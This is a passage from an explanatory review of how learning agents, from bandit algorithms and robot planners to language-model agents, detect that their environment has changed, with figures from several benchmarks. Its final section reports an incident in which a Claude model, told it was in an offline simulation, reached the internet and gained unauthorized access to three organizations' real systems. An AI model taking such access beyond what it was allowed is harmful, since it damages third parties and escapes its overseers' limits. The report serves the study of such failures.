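An agent can also adapt to change without detecting it. It might learn only from a sliding window of recent data, give older data less weight, or restart on a fixed schedule. None of these methods gives false alarms, but even when nothing changes, they discard or down-weight data that is still useful.

If the gripper estimates its success rate from the last 100 grasps, the estimate is typically off by about 3 percentage points, and grasps from before a tear affect it for another 100 attempts. Using only the last 25 grasps lets the estimate adapt four times as fast but doubles the typical error. If the robot instead restarts its learning every 1,000 attempts and pads tear every 5,000, it takes about 500 attempts on average to respond to a tear, and about four in five restarts discard knowledge that was still correct.

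The best window or schedule depends on how often the world changes, which the agent may not know. For a run of length T with N changes, RestartQ-UCB, which restarts on a schedule, has a regret bound proportional to N^(1/3) × T^(2/3) if it is given N. A version that is not given N has a bound that grows as T^(3/4). If N stays the same and the run becomes 100 times longer, the bounds for these two versions grow about 22-fold and 32-fold, while DARLING's grows about 10-fold.

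Detection has less of an advantage when the world drifts constantly. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares a related method, DAL, with WeightUCB, which gives recent data more weight and was told how much each environment would vary. The tests used bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards. At the slowest drift tested, WeightUCB's regret was 3.4 times DAL's in one type of problem and 7.3 times in another. As the drift became faster, WeightUCB overtook DAL in two of the three types and came within 3–4% of it in the third.

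Gerogiannis and colleagues suggest that when the environment drifts slowly, recent data stay almost as useful as they would be if nothing changed, so the agent can learn normally and restart occasionally. Fast drift can make the agent's estimates wrong before the detector has enough evidence to trigger a restart.

Some agents can detect changes from their ordinary work, without interrupting it to run probes. *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (2026) studies a controller that learns to keep a system's output steady. Under ideal control, only unpredictable noise remains in the output, so the controller can look for changes by comparing the output with this noise level. The method works for a restricted class of changes that show up in the output during normal operation, and the controller still has to explore after each restart.

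## How well do the detectors built into planning and reinforcement-learning agents work?

An agent that plans, or learns from rewards, usually has a detailed model of its surroundings, so it can check much more than whether its last grasp succeeded. Such agents' detectors range from a simple count of failed predictions to comparisons inside a neural network. Few of these detectors have a guaranteed average run length, so only experiments can show how often they give false alarms and how long they take to detect a change.

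### Replanning after every mismatch

In classical planning, the model gives every action a definite result. The agent plans a sequence of actions to reach its goal, carries it out, and compares each new state with the predicted one, a check known as execution monitoring. If the two differ, the agent makes a new plan from its actual state or repairs the old one. Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* that both responses assume that the model is accurate enough and that noise or a rare event caused the mismatch.

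A robot that plans this way expects every grasp to succeed. To move 100 parts with an intact pad, it needs about 111 attempts and replans about 11 times. With a torn pad, it needs about 167 attempts and replans about 67 times. It finishes the job in both cases but never corrects its model, however often it replans. If it treated every mismatch as a sign of change, it would give a false alarm about once every ten attempts.

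Mohan and colleagues' agent design, HYDRA, copes with ordinary randomness by replanning. In a task based on Minecraft, for example, the number of logs from a felled tree varies. HYDRA plans with a deterministic model in which every tree yields the largest number, so it replans when it gets too few. HYDRA needs a separate test to decide whether the model itself has become wrong.

### Tests with a hidden change

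DARPA's SAIL-ON programme gave researchers a common way to test such agents. The programme, now complete, sought AI systems that act appropriately in novel situations, according to DARPA's *SAIL-ON*. A trial starts with ordinary data and then introduces a lasting change at a time hidden from the agent. The CartPole agent with Weibull thresholds went through such trials.

DARPA SAIL-ON's *Open World Novelty Detection (OND)* describes the version of the evaluation for image and video recognition. After each batch of data, the agent reports a probability that the world has changed. In other runs, the evaluators tell the agent exactly when the change happens, a signal they call the "red light". An agent that does well only with the red light can adapt to the change but can't detect it.

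Holder, Eaves and colleagues, in *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties*, score detection with three of the programme's measures:

- The false positive rate is the share of trials with at least one alarm before the change.
- The correct detection rate is the share of trials in which the agent gives an alarm after the change and none before it.
- The delay is the number of episodes between the change and the alarm, averaged over correctly detected trials only.

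The average delay leaves out every trial in which the agent never detected the change. The scores also depend on when the change is scheduled. In the smart-home trials, which lasted 200 days, the change came at random between day 30 and day 50. A detector that ignored the data and always gave an alarm on day 51 would have a perfect detection rate, no false positives and an average delay of about 11 days. Holder and colleagues note that agents do not normally know when a change is coming, or whether one is coming at all.

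Some tests make detection too easy. In *NovPhy*, which uses the video game Angry Birds, the solution to the normal tasks always stops working after the change, so the agent only has to notice that its usual shot fails. The designers acknowledge that this makes detection trivial, but they cared more about whether agents could adapt. Human players still detected the changes and adapted to them better and faster than the 11 agents tested.

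### Counting failed predictions

*Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes WorldCloner, an agent that uses one of the simplest tests for change. WorldCloner learns rules that predict the effect of each action in each situation. For example, a rule might be that using the yellow key on a locked door unlocks it. The agent declares a change when the outcome contradicts the same rule twice in a row, or when its predictions keep failing in the same state.

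Balloch and colleagues tested WorldCloner in deterministic grid worlds, where its predictions became almost perfect after about 2,000 training steps. In such a world, even one failed prediction is strong evidence of a change. But for a gripper that normally fails one grasp in ten, the same rule would give a false alarm every 110 attempts on average.

WorldCloner can also represent chance by keeping several rules for the same action, such as one in which a sticky lock opens and one in which it stays shut. But if the agent treats both outcomes as normal, neither breaks a rule, so the agent will never detect that the lock has started to stick more often. To detect this, it would have to compare how often each outcome occurs with the frequency it expects.

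The experiments measured how quickly the agent relearned its task, but not its false alarms. They also included an example of a dormant change. In one maze, a pool of lava that the agent had learned to avoid became safe to cross, which opened a shorter route. The old route still worked, so the agent had little reason to go near the lava. WorldCloner took more than 25,000 steps to react, as did a standard learning agent without a world model (a learned model that predicts what will happen next). Both reacted eventually because their behaviour still varied slightly. DreamerV2, an agent that trains its policy entirely on its world model's predictions, did not find the shortcut in 2.5 million steps. Its world model kept predicting that the lava was deadly, so its policy kept avoiding the lava, and the model never received evidence that the lava was now safe. DARLING's random probes are meant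 to detect such changes.

### Measuring the size of a mismatch

HYDRA measures how far its predictions are from what happened. After carrying out a plan of n steps, it simulates the same plan in its model and computes

C = (1/n) × Σ γⁱ × ‖observed state i − predicted state i‖,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Small errors in sensing and rounding accumulate over a plan, so γ gives later mismatches less weight. The agent ignores any score below a threshold that the designer of the planning model sets by hand.

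That threshold depends on how accurate the planning model is. Mohan and colleagues set it at 0.009 for a version of CartPole, which their model describes closely, and at 10 for Science Birds, a research version of Angry Birds. The Science Birds score adds 50 for each pig whose survival the model predicted wrongly, plus any error in the bird's predicted maximum height, so one wrongly predicted pig exceeds the threshold.

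In Science Birds, the agent declares a change only if the score exceeds the threshold in more than three consecutive episodes. If each normal episode independently had a 10% chance of exceeding it, the agent would give a false alarm every 11,110 episodes on average. If the model were less accurate and the chance were 30%, it would give one every 175. The false alarm rate therefore depends heavily on how often normal episodes exceed the threshold, which Mohan and colleagues would have to measure in unchanged episodes.

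Two other checks cover changes that this score might miss. In the first, a neural network predicts the reward for each shot, and if its error stays large for more than three episodes in a row, the agent treats that as a change. The second raises an alarm as soon as an object of an unknown type appears. The agent then fires a bird at the object, which is a simple form of probing.

Mohan and colleagues count a shift in the probabilities of outcomes as novelty, but HYDRA's deterministic model can't represent such a shift. If each grasp were an episode, a failed grasp would get the same score before and after the tear, so the agent could only count failures in a row.

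### Surprise in a smart home

OTACON, the system that Holder and colleagues tested, uses a probabilistic model. It monitors sensor data from a home where another program is used to recognize the resident's activities. OTACON learns a joint probability distribution over the sensor features from normal data, then computes the surprisal, −log p(x), of each new observation x. It passes these values to a change-point detector, which estimates the run length much as Adams and MacKay's method does. OTACON declares a change when the probability of a change is high enough.

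For the gripper, a failure has a surprisal of 2.30 and a success 0.11. The average is 0.33 with an intact pad and 0.98 with a torn one, so a tear would show up clearly. But some changes don't affect surprisal. If the model gives two outcomes a probability of 50% each, both have the same surprisal, so one could become nine times as common as the other without changing the surprisals.

Holder and colleagues used sensor readings from four real homes to run 90 trials for each of eight kinds of change. OTACON's developers did not know what the changes would be. The table compares OTACON with IncKS, a standard test that looks for changes in each feature separately.

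| What changed | OTACON: correct detections | OTACON: trials with a false alarm | OTACON: average delay in days | IncKS: correct detections | IncKS: trials with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More sensors worked | 17% | 0% | 103 | 22% | 78% |
| The resident's routine shifted | 94% | 3% | 13.5 | 12% | 88% |
| Another resident's behaviour appeared | 90% | 2% | 6.5 | 89% | 11% |
| Sensors in one room stopped | 17% | 1% | 95 | 37% | 63% |
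| Visitors arrived | 91% | 9% | 0.9 | 87% | 14% |
| Cold set off motion sensors | 57% | 11% | 36.5 | 90% | 9% |
| The resident pretended to go out | 87% | 0% | 18.7 | 28% | 72% |
| Activities speeded up | 22% | 0% | 48 | 29% | 71% |

OTACON gave a false alarm in only 24 of the 720 trials. If false alarms are equally likely on every normal day, that is about one every 1,200 days. Its detection rate was poor for three of the eight changes. Holder and colleagues explain that these changes hardly affected how well the program recognized activities, so there was little need to respond to them. That is reasonable if the user cares only about the program's accuracy, but someone who wants to know that all the bedroom sensors have failed would need a different detector.

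The false alarms came before the change, so their frequency can't depend on what the change was, and the differences in the false-alarm columns come mostly from the homes. With the same settings, IncKS gave a false alarm in 63–78% of trials in one home but only 9–14% in the tests that used two others. OTACON showed the opposite pattern, giving one false alarm in 360 trials in the first home and 20 in 270 in the others. A threshold that suits one environment can therefore be far too low for another, even when both are ordinary homes with the same kinds of sensors.

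IncKS needed considerable tuning to do even this well. With default settings, both IncKS and DDM, a method that monitors the program's error rate, gave an early alarm in almost every trial. After tuning, DDM still gave false alarms in 76–100% of trials, because accuracy varied greatly from day to day even when the home had not changed. But IncKS correctly detected the effect of cold weather more often than OTACON did, with fewer false alarms and a shorter delay.

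### Comparing a world model's predictions

Zollicoffer and colleagues built their detector into DreamerV2's world model. The model computes a compact description z of the current situation from the current camera image x and a history h of earlier images and actions. It first predicts z from h alone, then revises the prediction using x. The KL divergence between the revised and the original prediction measures how unexpected the image was.

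To decide how much surprise is too much, the detector makes two further predictions, one from the image without any history and one from neither. It gives an alarm when the following inequality, called the KL bound, fails:

D( p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h) ) ≤ D( p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | ∅) ) − D( p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | ∅, x) ),

where ∅ stands for an empty history. The left side is the surprise. The right side measures how much the image alone improves on a blind guess. In a familiar environment, the history predicts the next image well, so the surprise stays below this limit. After a change, the surprise should rise. The limit may also fall, because the model can no longer interpret the image properly. If the image alone makes the prediction worse than a blind guess, the right side is negative and the detector always gives an alarm, since a KL divergence can't be negative.

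Zollicoffer and colleagues compared the KL bound with RIQN, an earlier detector that combines an ensemble of neural networks with CUSUM. In their tests, RIQN used five networks to predict each feature of the next observation and fed each feature's average error into a separate CUSUM. The team tuned the CUSUM settings for each environment and recorded 300 episodes for each change, using fully trained agents that did not adapt.

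The KL bound's false positive rate was at most 1% in every unchanged environment. RIQN's averaged 31% in Atari video games and 28% in simulations of robots and other moving bodies, and reached 68% in one of those simulations. Zollicoffer and colleagues do not specify whether these rates are per step or per episode. If they are per step, even a 1% rate would mean an average of one false alarm every 100 steps.

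The next table gives some of the delays, in steps. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a random observation from the changed world than to one from the unchanged world. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Environment and change | KL bound: delay | RIQN: delay | KL bound: AUC | RIQN: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway (Atari): cars become invisible | under 0.01 | 2.9 | over 0.99 | 0.94 |
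| Boxing (Atari): one arm stops working | 53 | 348 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Kangaroo (Atari): hardest difficulty | under 0.01 | 94 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| Walker: slightly longer thigh | under 0.01 | 8.1 | over 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Cart-pole: heavier pole | 52 | 6.2 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Cart-pole: slightly more damping | 20 | 5.3 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Cart-pole: much more damping | 25 | 1.7 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Quadruped: slightly more damping | 90 | 94 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
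| Quadruped: much more damping | 113 | 103 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The KL bound was faster than RIQN for all 12 changes to Atari games, but for only 12 of the 24 changes to the simulated bodies. Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest that RIQN may have been faster in the other 12 because it accepted more false alarms. The results for cart-pole damping, which makes the joints resist movement, support this explanation. RIQN gave an alarm within about five steps even though its scores barely distinguished the changed world from the unchanged one, so many of these alarms would probably have come without the change. RIQN's advantage with the heavier pole looks more genuine, since its scores also separated the two worlds better than the KL bound's did.

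In Kangaroo, RIQN's scores separated the two versions of the game almost perfectly, but its CUSUMs still took 94 steps to give an alarm. CUSUM loses its guarantees when it adds up prediction errors instead of likelihood ratios, so its speed depends on how well the user has tuned it. Running one CUSUM per feature also increases the chance of a false alarm unless the user raises the threshold.

Neither detector recognized the damped quadruped. The KL bound scored almost exactly at chance and took about 100 steps to raise an alarm, possibly because stiffer joints change the movement only a little from one image to the next, so no single step looks very surprising.

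### Does the KL bound really need no threshold?

The detector uses the right side of the KL inequality as its threshold, and the world model recalculates this threshold at every step. The user does not have to set it by hand, which Zollicoffer and colleagues consider the KL bound's main advantage, but the user also can't raise it to make false alarms rarer.

This detector can raise false alarms on the gripper. Suppose z records only whether a grasp succeeded, and the image shows the result clearly. The probability of a failure is 10% based on the history and 50% based on a blind guess. When a grasp fails, the surprise is log 10, or 2.30, which exceeds the limit of log 2, or 0.69. The detector would therefore raise an alarm at every failure, or about once every ten attempts, even with an intact pad.

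If z also describes the position of the robot's arm, the limit will be higher, because the history predicts the position much better than a blind guess does. If this adds 5 to the limit, no failure will trigger an alarm, even after the pad has torn, because each one still has a surprise of only 2.30. The method tests each step separately, as a Shewhart chart does, so it can't detect that familiar failures have become more frequent.

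The theoretical argument for the bound also ignores noise. It assumes that training has reduced the surprise to zero, so the image adds no information beyond what the model could predict from the history. Training cannot achieve this for a gripper that fails at random. Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is a useful approximation that may fail even when nothing has changed.

The choice of world model affects the detector's sensitivity much as a threshold would. With DreamerV2, the average delay in Freeway was under 0.01 steps for all three changes tested. With a transformer-based world model instead, the delays were 3 to 13 steps. Early in training, the detector flags every new observation because the model cannot yet predict anything.

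### An alarm for the wrong reason

A world model trained alongside a policy learns mainly about the places the policy visits. Zollicoffer and colleagues showed how this can cause false alarms, using a small grid world with two rooms and a door between them. During training, the agent always started on the left and went through the door to a goal on the right. The team then disabled the goal and started the agent on the right. The detector should have raised an alarm when the agent reached the disabled goal, but it often did so instead when the agent looked back through the open door, a view it had rarely or never seen in training.

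The KL bound identified the real change with 0.49 accuracy, and RIQN with 0.21. When the team trained the agent from both sides of the door, the KL bound's accuracy rose to 0.91. The detector was the same, so the improvement came from a world model that covered more of the original environment.

The environment had changed in this experiment, but many of the alarms came from the door, which had always been there. An operator who checked the door would have found nothing wrong and might have dismissed the alarm. Broader training helps, but it requires knowing in advance which unfamiliar views the agent might encounter. Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement conflicts with their assumption that nobody can anticipate novelties.

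### Monitoring rewards

An agent without a model can still monitor its rewards. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) test this approach in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In their task, a "speaker" sees the colour of the goal and sends a message to a "listener", which must move to the matching landmark. Both agents receive the same reward and learn a code for the colours by trial and error. After 20,000 episodes, either the landmarks change colour or the reward moves to a different landmark.

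Their detector, PPR, works in three steps:

1. It averages the total reward over the last eight episodes.
2. It measures how much this average has been changing, giving more weight to recent episodes.
3. It compares the latest ten values of that measure with earlier ones, using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two distributions.

Saberi Khomami and Vassileva compared PPR with a version that skips the second step and a version that applies the test directly to the rewards. The table gives averages over three runs for each kind of change, except for the delays in the last row, which come from the one run in three that had a detection.

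| Detector | Alarms before the change (colours / reward) | Delay in episodes (colours / reward) |
|---|---|---|
| PPR | 8.3 / 10.7 | 262 / 251 |
| Average reward only | 300 / 298 | 52 / 104 |
| Unprocessed reward | 0.3 / 0 | 4,178 / 18,424 |

The version that uses only the average reward had the shortest delays, but they are not evidence that it detected the change. It gave about 300 alarms in the 20,000 episodes before the change, or about one every 67 episodes. Random alarms at that rate would also produce an average delay of about 67 episodes.

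PPR gave a false alarm about every 2,000 episodes, and its detection delays were much shorter, so it probably responded to the changes. But the evidence is weak because there were only three runs of each kind, and the settings came from a comparison that included the same colour-change runs. In that comparison, modest adjustments to the settings moved the average delay from 142 to 1,100 episodes, and one setting missed the change in all three runs. The agents were also still learning throughout, which changes the rewards even if the environment stays the same.

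An agent that monitors its rewards can detect a change only after the change has affected its results. Zollicoffer and colleagues avoid reward-based detection because an agent may take many actions before the next reward arrives, and by then it may be too late to prevent harm. But a reward monitor isn't triggered by changes that don't affect the task, and it doesn't need to predict camera images.

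### Gradual, rare and repeated changes

Almost all of these tests used one sudden, lasting change per trial. Mohan and colleagues also assume the change comes between episodes. They borrow the single-change assumption from fault diagnosis, where two independent faults at once are much less likely than one. But that argument doesn't cover a pad that wears out slowly or a camera fault that comes and goes. A detector that compares recent data with slightly older data may miss slow wear, because each stretch looks much like the one before.

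Every trial also contained a change, whereas most robots spend nearly all their time in an unchanged world. If a detector has a false alarm rate of 1% per episode and the world changes once every 1,000 episodes, the user would get about ten false alarms for every real change. The smart-home trials had only 30 to 50 normal days each, and the changes to the simulated bodies came within the first 30 steps of an episode. Such short periods can reveal frequent false alarms, but they provide little information about a detector meant to run for years.

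Simulated changes also tend to be easy to detect. Invisible cars and lava that no longer burns directly contradict the agent's expectations, while a torn pad only makes an ordinary failure more common. The change most like the torn pad in these experiments was cold weather in the smart home, which set off familiar motion sensors at random more often. OTACON detected it correctly in only 57% of trials, after more than a month on average.

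## Do language-model agents notice when their environment changes?

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model reads its task and a record of events so far, writes its next action, such as a command or a software tool call, and then reads the result. Its expectations about that result come from its training and the record. It usually has no explicit nominal model, running total of evidence, or alarm threshold that a user could adjust.

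Researchers have to infer a language-model agent's trade-off between false alarms and delay from its behaviour. Suppose a tool works on 90% of calls. An agent that gives up on the tool after one error will soon abandon it even when it is working normally. If the agent instead retries forever, it avoids false alarms but never detects a broken tool.

Most tests of these agents measure whether they complete a task after a change, and an agent can fail for several reasons. It may have received no evidence of the change. It may have misread the evidence, for example by mistaking a permanent fault for a temporary one. Or it may have understood the change but kept to its old plan.

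### Tools that swap names

*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 28 simulated tools for jobs such as reading files and checking network connections. In the control condition, the tools had ordinary names. In every other condition, the tool names were random strings and the input and output labels were meaningless, so agents had to find out what each tool did by trying it. Agents completed an episode only if they solved all five of its tasks.

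Toh and colleagues then added three complications, separately and then together. With drift, seven of the 28 tools swapped names before each new task. With timeouts, each valid call had a 15% chance of returning a timeout message. With time limits, the agent had to finish certain sequences within ten actions. The table shows the average share of episodes completed. The last column covers only the six models that completed more than 10% of episodes once the names were hidden.

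| Condition | All 15 models | Six most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names | 93% | 98% |
| Hidden names | 32% | 77% |
| Hidden names and timeouts | 26% | 63% |
| Hidden names and drift | 23% | 57% |
| Hidden names and time limits | 19% | 46% |
| Hidden names and all three complications | 3% | 8% |

Hiding the names accounts for 61 of the 90 points lost in the fall from 93% to 3%. Those points are lost before anything has changed, so most of the fall is not a failure to cope with change. With the names hidden, nine of the 15 models already scored close to zero. Among the other six, drift alone lowered scores by 20 points and timeouts alone lowered them by 13.

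The complications hurt performance much more together than separately. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 completed every episode with drift alone, every episode with timeouts alone and 70% with time limits alone, but none with all three. One likely reason is that it used about 37 actions per task to cope with drift, so it had little chance of meeting a limit of ten. Toh and colleagues did not test the complications in pairs, so their results can't confirm this.

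### Were the timeouts hard to tell from drift?

The agent rarely has to judge whether a run of ambiguous failures is too long to be chance, although Toh and colleagues present the timeouts as a test of whether agents can distinguish passing noise from a lasting change. The agent receives a message identifying each timeout, and timeouts are no more likely after a tool has moved than before, so they are never evidence of a change. A response from the wrong tool is conclusive, because it can't happen unless the names have changed. Each tool keeps its output labels when its name changes, so an agent that has used the tool before can also tell which one answered.

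Claude Sonnet 5 immediately repeated the call after 72% of timeouts, while GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, never did. Toh and colleagues interpret frequent retries as a sign that a model has recognized noise. But Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash repeated only 13% of timed-out calls immediately and 19% at any point, and it still completed 85% of episodes with timeouts. An agent may not retry a call it made while exploring because it no longer needs the result.

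When all three complications were present, the share of calls that agents eventually repeated fell for eight models and rose for seven. The paper nevertheless reports that most models retried less persistently, as if they could no longer tell noise from change.

A better sign of a missed change is a stale call, in which the agent uses a name that no longer belongs to the tool it wants. Some stale calls are unavoidable because the agent has to call a tool's old name to discover that the tool has moved. Each task needs four tools, and each drift moves a quarter of all tools, so about one of the four will have moved. With drift alone, Gemini 3.5 Flash made 0.9 stale calls per task and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B made 3.7.

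In one episode, Qwen had found a tool that searched for files. After the tool names changed, calls to the old name returned empty results. Qwen kept calling it with different search patterns, guessing that the file might have a number in its name. An empty result can also mean that no file matches, so this was one of the few ambiguous situations in the test. One more search was reasonable, but Qwen continued for several steps without questioning the tool.

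Four models also worked with a notebook in which they recorded what each tool did, something close to an explicit nominal model. The notebook raised completion with drift by 14 points on average. It reduced Qwen's stale calls from 3.7 to 2.1 per task, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 2.4 to 2.8. If an agent doesn't revise its notes, they can lead it to keep relying on old beliefs.

Even agents that noticed the drift recovered from it inefficiently. The seven tools exchanged names in a ring. If a familiar name now leads to a different known tool, the agent can try that tool's old name next, and repeating this step finds the missing tool within six extra calls. On the later tasks, this method would average 4.25 extra calls per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 5.6 times as many and Claude Sonnet 5 used 7.5 times as many. Gemini tried the correct next name 11% of the time, no more often than chance.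 Both models still solved nearly all these tasks by searching widely, so slow recovery doesn't show that an agent missed the change.

### Rules that change without notice

A tool that returns the wrong kind of output gives the agent an obvious clue that something has changed. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) studies changes that break nothing and only make the agent's decisions score worse.

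Each of the 256 episodes simulates a job such as scheduling work in a factory. The agent sees cases described by eight numbers and chooses one of four actions for each. A hidden rule based on three of the numbers determines how well each action scores. The agent handles 12 batches of eight cases, and before each batch it may test up to 16 cases of its own design to see what every action would score. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes without warning. A different number replaces one of the three that mattered, and one of the remaining two reverses its effect.

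Just before the change and again at the end, Wang and colleagues asked each agent which numbers mattered and in which direction. They calculated change recognition by comparing the differences between these two reports with the real changes, penalizing both missed and invented changes. In the table, random choices would score 0% on average, and a perfect score is 100%.

| Model | Score | Old cases tested again after the change | Change recognition | Episodes with identical reports |
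|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 0.2 | 6% | 33% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 35% | 0.7 | 10% | 66% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 21% | 0.1 | 10% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 1.0 | 14% | 30% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38% | 5.5 | 26% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 53% | 16.0 | 45% | 29% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 62% | 7.0 | 48% | 22% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 67% | 10.3 | 64% | 12% |

The agents' scores contained evidence of the change. For the six models that had learned enough to do clearly better than chance, scores fell by an average of 27 points in the first batch after the change. In the last two batches, they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level. Yet across all models, the two reports were identical in 36% of episodes. In some of these episodes, the agent may have suspected a change without working out what it was.

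Change recognition measures more than whether an agent notices a change, because an agent that never learned the old rule can't correctly report how the rule changed. Llama gave a different report in two thirds of episodes, but almost none of the differences matched the real change.

Wang and colleagues also could not measure how often agents falsely report a change, because in the episodes without a change they asked for only one report, at the end. A model with few identical reports may therefore be alert to change, or it may just revise its opinions often.

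### The value of testing an old case again

The feedback in this test has no noise. The same action on the same case always earns the same score until the rule changes, so a different score proves that the rule has changed. Each change altered the best action for at least a quarter of typical cases, so if an agent repeated 16 typical old cases, the chance that none would have a new best action is at most about 1%. A low-scoring batch is weaker evidence of a change, because the agent may have misunderstood the rule or met unusually difficult cases.

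The instructions partly discouraged this check. They told agents to avoid redundant tests, such as repeating the same case, although they also told them that the rule might change between batches and that a markedly worse batch could be a reason to test more. Some models may have tested few old cases because they followed the advice about redundant tests.

For the five highest-scoring models, agents tended to recognize changes better in episodes where they tested more old cases. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two always rose together, ranged from 0.25 for DeepSeek to 0.66 for Qwen3.8-27B. This does not prove that the tests caused the recognition, since an agent that already suspects a change has more reason to test old cases.

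An experiment with seven of the models gives some evidence that testing helps agents recognize changes. When Wang and colleagues required tests before every batch, recognition improved in five of the seven, and the average rose from 23% to 26%. Qwen3.8-27B improved most, from 26% to 39%. But the extra tests did not help the agents choose better actions overall. Their average score fell by 1.4 points, a difference small enough to be chance.

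Without the change, the seven models scored 5.3 points higher on average. The gain was 15 points for DeepSeek but less than one for GPT-6-Sol and for Llama. Llama had hardly learned the first rule, so the change could barely lower its score. GPT-6-Sol seems to have recovered well enough that the change had almost no effect on its overall score.

Seeing more past evidence did not make agents better at noticing change. Normally, each batch disappeared from the agent's record after the agent had chosen its actions. When the agent could see all earlier batches, scores rose by 10 points on average, but change recognition fell slightly, from 23% to 21%. Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped testing old cases, and its change recognition fell from 26% to 14%. Wang and colleagues suggest that it relied on outdated evidence.

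Agents can also misread conclusive evidence that they have collected themselves. In one factory episode, rising production called for milder action before the change and stronger action after it. GPT-6-Sol tested two cases that differed only in this trend. In the case with the higher trend, a mild action scored 0.51 instead of 0.67 and a stronger one scored 0.12 instead of −0.08, which showed that the effect of the trend had reversed. GPT-6-Sol still chose the strongest action when production was falling steeply, and received the lowest possible score. At the end, it correctly reported that a new number had become relevant, but gave the old direction for the trend. Overall, agents recognized replaced numbers about three times as often as reversed effects.

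### From noticing a problem to changing the plan

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava et al., 2026) examined how far agents get after they encounter a change. The agents worked by typing commands into a terminal. A system called AGNI took tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could solve, identified an assumption behind each solution, and altered the computer so that the assumption failed. For example, the folder where an agent would normally save its work might no longer accept new files. The goal stayed the same, and the task was still solvable.

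On the largest of three sets of tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84% to 53% when part of the computer was altered. Agents interacted with the altered part in 91–99% of attempts, so lack of contact with it explains little of the drop. When the instructions described the change but gave no advice on handling it, the models recovered an average of 72% of their lost performance.

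Singh and colleagues used a language model to judge, step by step, whether each agent had recognized that something was wrong, diagnosed the cause and revised its plan.

| Model | Recognized a problem | Diagnosed it | Revised its plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 79% | 78% |
| Grok-4.20 | 80% | 55% | 47% |

The two models noticed problems equally often, but xAI's Grok frequently failed to find the cause. In a further 8% of attempts, it found the cause but did not change its plan. Models that adapted poorly were also more likely to retry an approach that had already failed.

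The comparison probably favours GPT-5.5, because Singh and colleagues kept only altered tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once and used a judge based on GPT-5.5. Neither choice would explain why Grok so often recognized a problem without diagnosing it, unless the judge was unusually strict about Grok's diagnoses.

AGNI alters the computer before the agent starts work, so the agent never sees the original version. Its expectations come from the many ordinary computers described in its training data. The tasks therefore test whether an agent can correct expectations that were wrong from the start, rather than detect a change partway through.

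*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 227 tasks in which the environment changes partway through. An agent might be about to buy the cheapest plane ticket when the prices change, or be following a route when a road closes. Some of the tasks become impossible, and the correct response is then to tell the user. Claude 4.6 Opus scored highest in the May 2026 tests, at 35%.

Hui and colleagues compared successful and failed attempts and found three common mistakes:

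- Agents kept acting on old information. One repeatedly tried to use a blocked route.
- Agents noticed an error but misjudged its cause. They took a legal restriction for a technical fault, or a missing record for a passing glitch.
- Agents changed their plan but did not check the result. One moved resources to where they were needed without checking whether there were enough.

The paper does not report how often each mistake occurred. All four models tested without the changes did better than they did with them. But the low scores also reflect the difficulty of the tasks themselves, so not every failure with a change was a failure to notice it.

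### When is a retry reasonable?

Hui and colleagues removed unpredictable behaviour from the tools, so an agent that blamed an error on a temporary fault was always wrong. In ordinary software, though, many errors disappear on a second attempt, so an agent that gave up after every error would abandon tools that work.

A retry is also a quick test of whether a service is broken. Suppose that a healthy service fails on 15% of calls, independently, and a broken one fails every time. Each failure then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.15, or about 6.7, in favor of the service being broken, and three failures in a row give a ratio of nearly 300. Even if only one service in 100 is broken, three failures raise the probability that this one is broken to about 75%. One or two retries are sensible, but ten identical ones take time and add little information. If glitches last for several minutes, successive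 failures are not independent, and the agent learns more by waiting before the next attempt than by retrying immediately.

Training can make agents better at handling such failures. Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on ordinary terminal tasks, which raised its success rate from 36% to 57% on ordinary tasks but only from 7% to 11% on altered ones. When half the training tasks were altered, the model solved 28% of new altered tasks and 56% of ordinary ones. The ordinary tasks provide a rough check for false alarms, because an agent that suspected changes everywhere would waste effort on them. The model's success rate on these tasks was nearly the same after both kinds of training, which suggests that false alarms were not a serious problem.

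### A simulation that was real

An agent can also start with false information about its environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a security test and gained unauthorized access to three organizations' real systems. In its alignment assessment that September, Anthropic explained that Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

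The environment had not changed during these tests, but the false description could explain whatever the models saw, since a good simulation should look real. Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation, and each realistic detail is twice as probable in the real world as in the simulation. The agent would need ten such independent details before it considered the two possibilities about equally likely. If it assumed that the simulation was perfect, every detail would have a likelihood ratio of 1, and no number of realistic details would change its belief.

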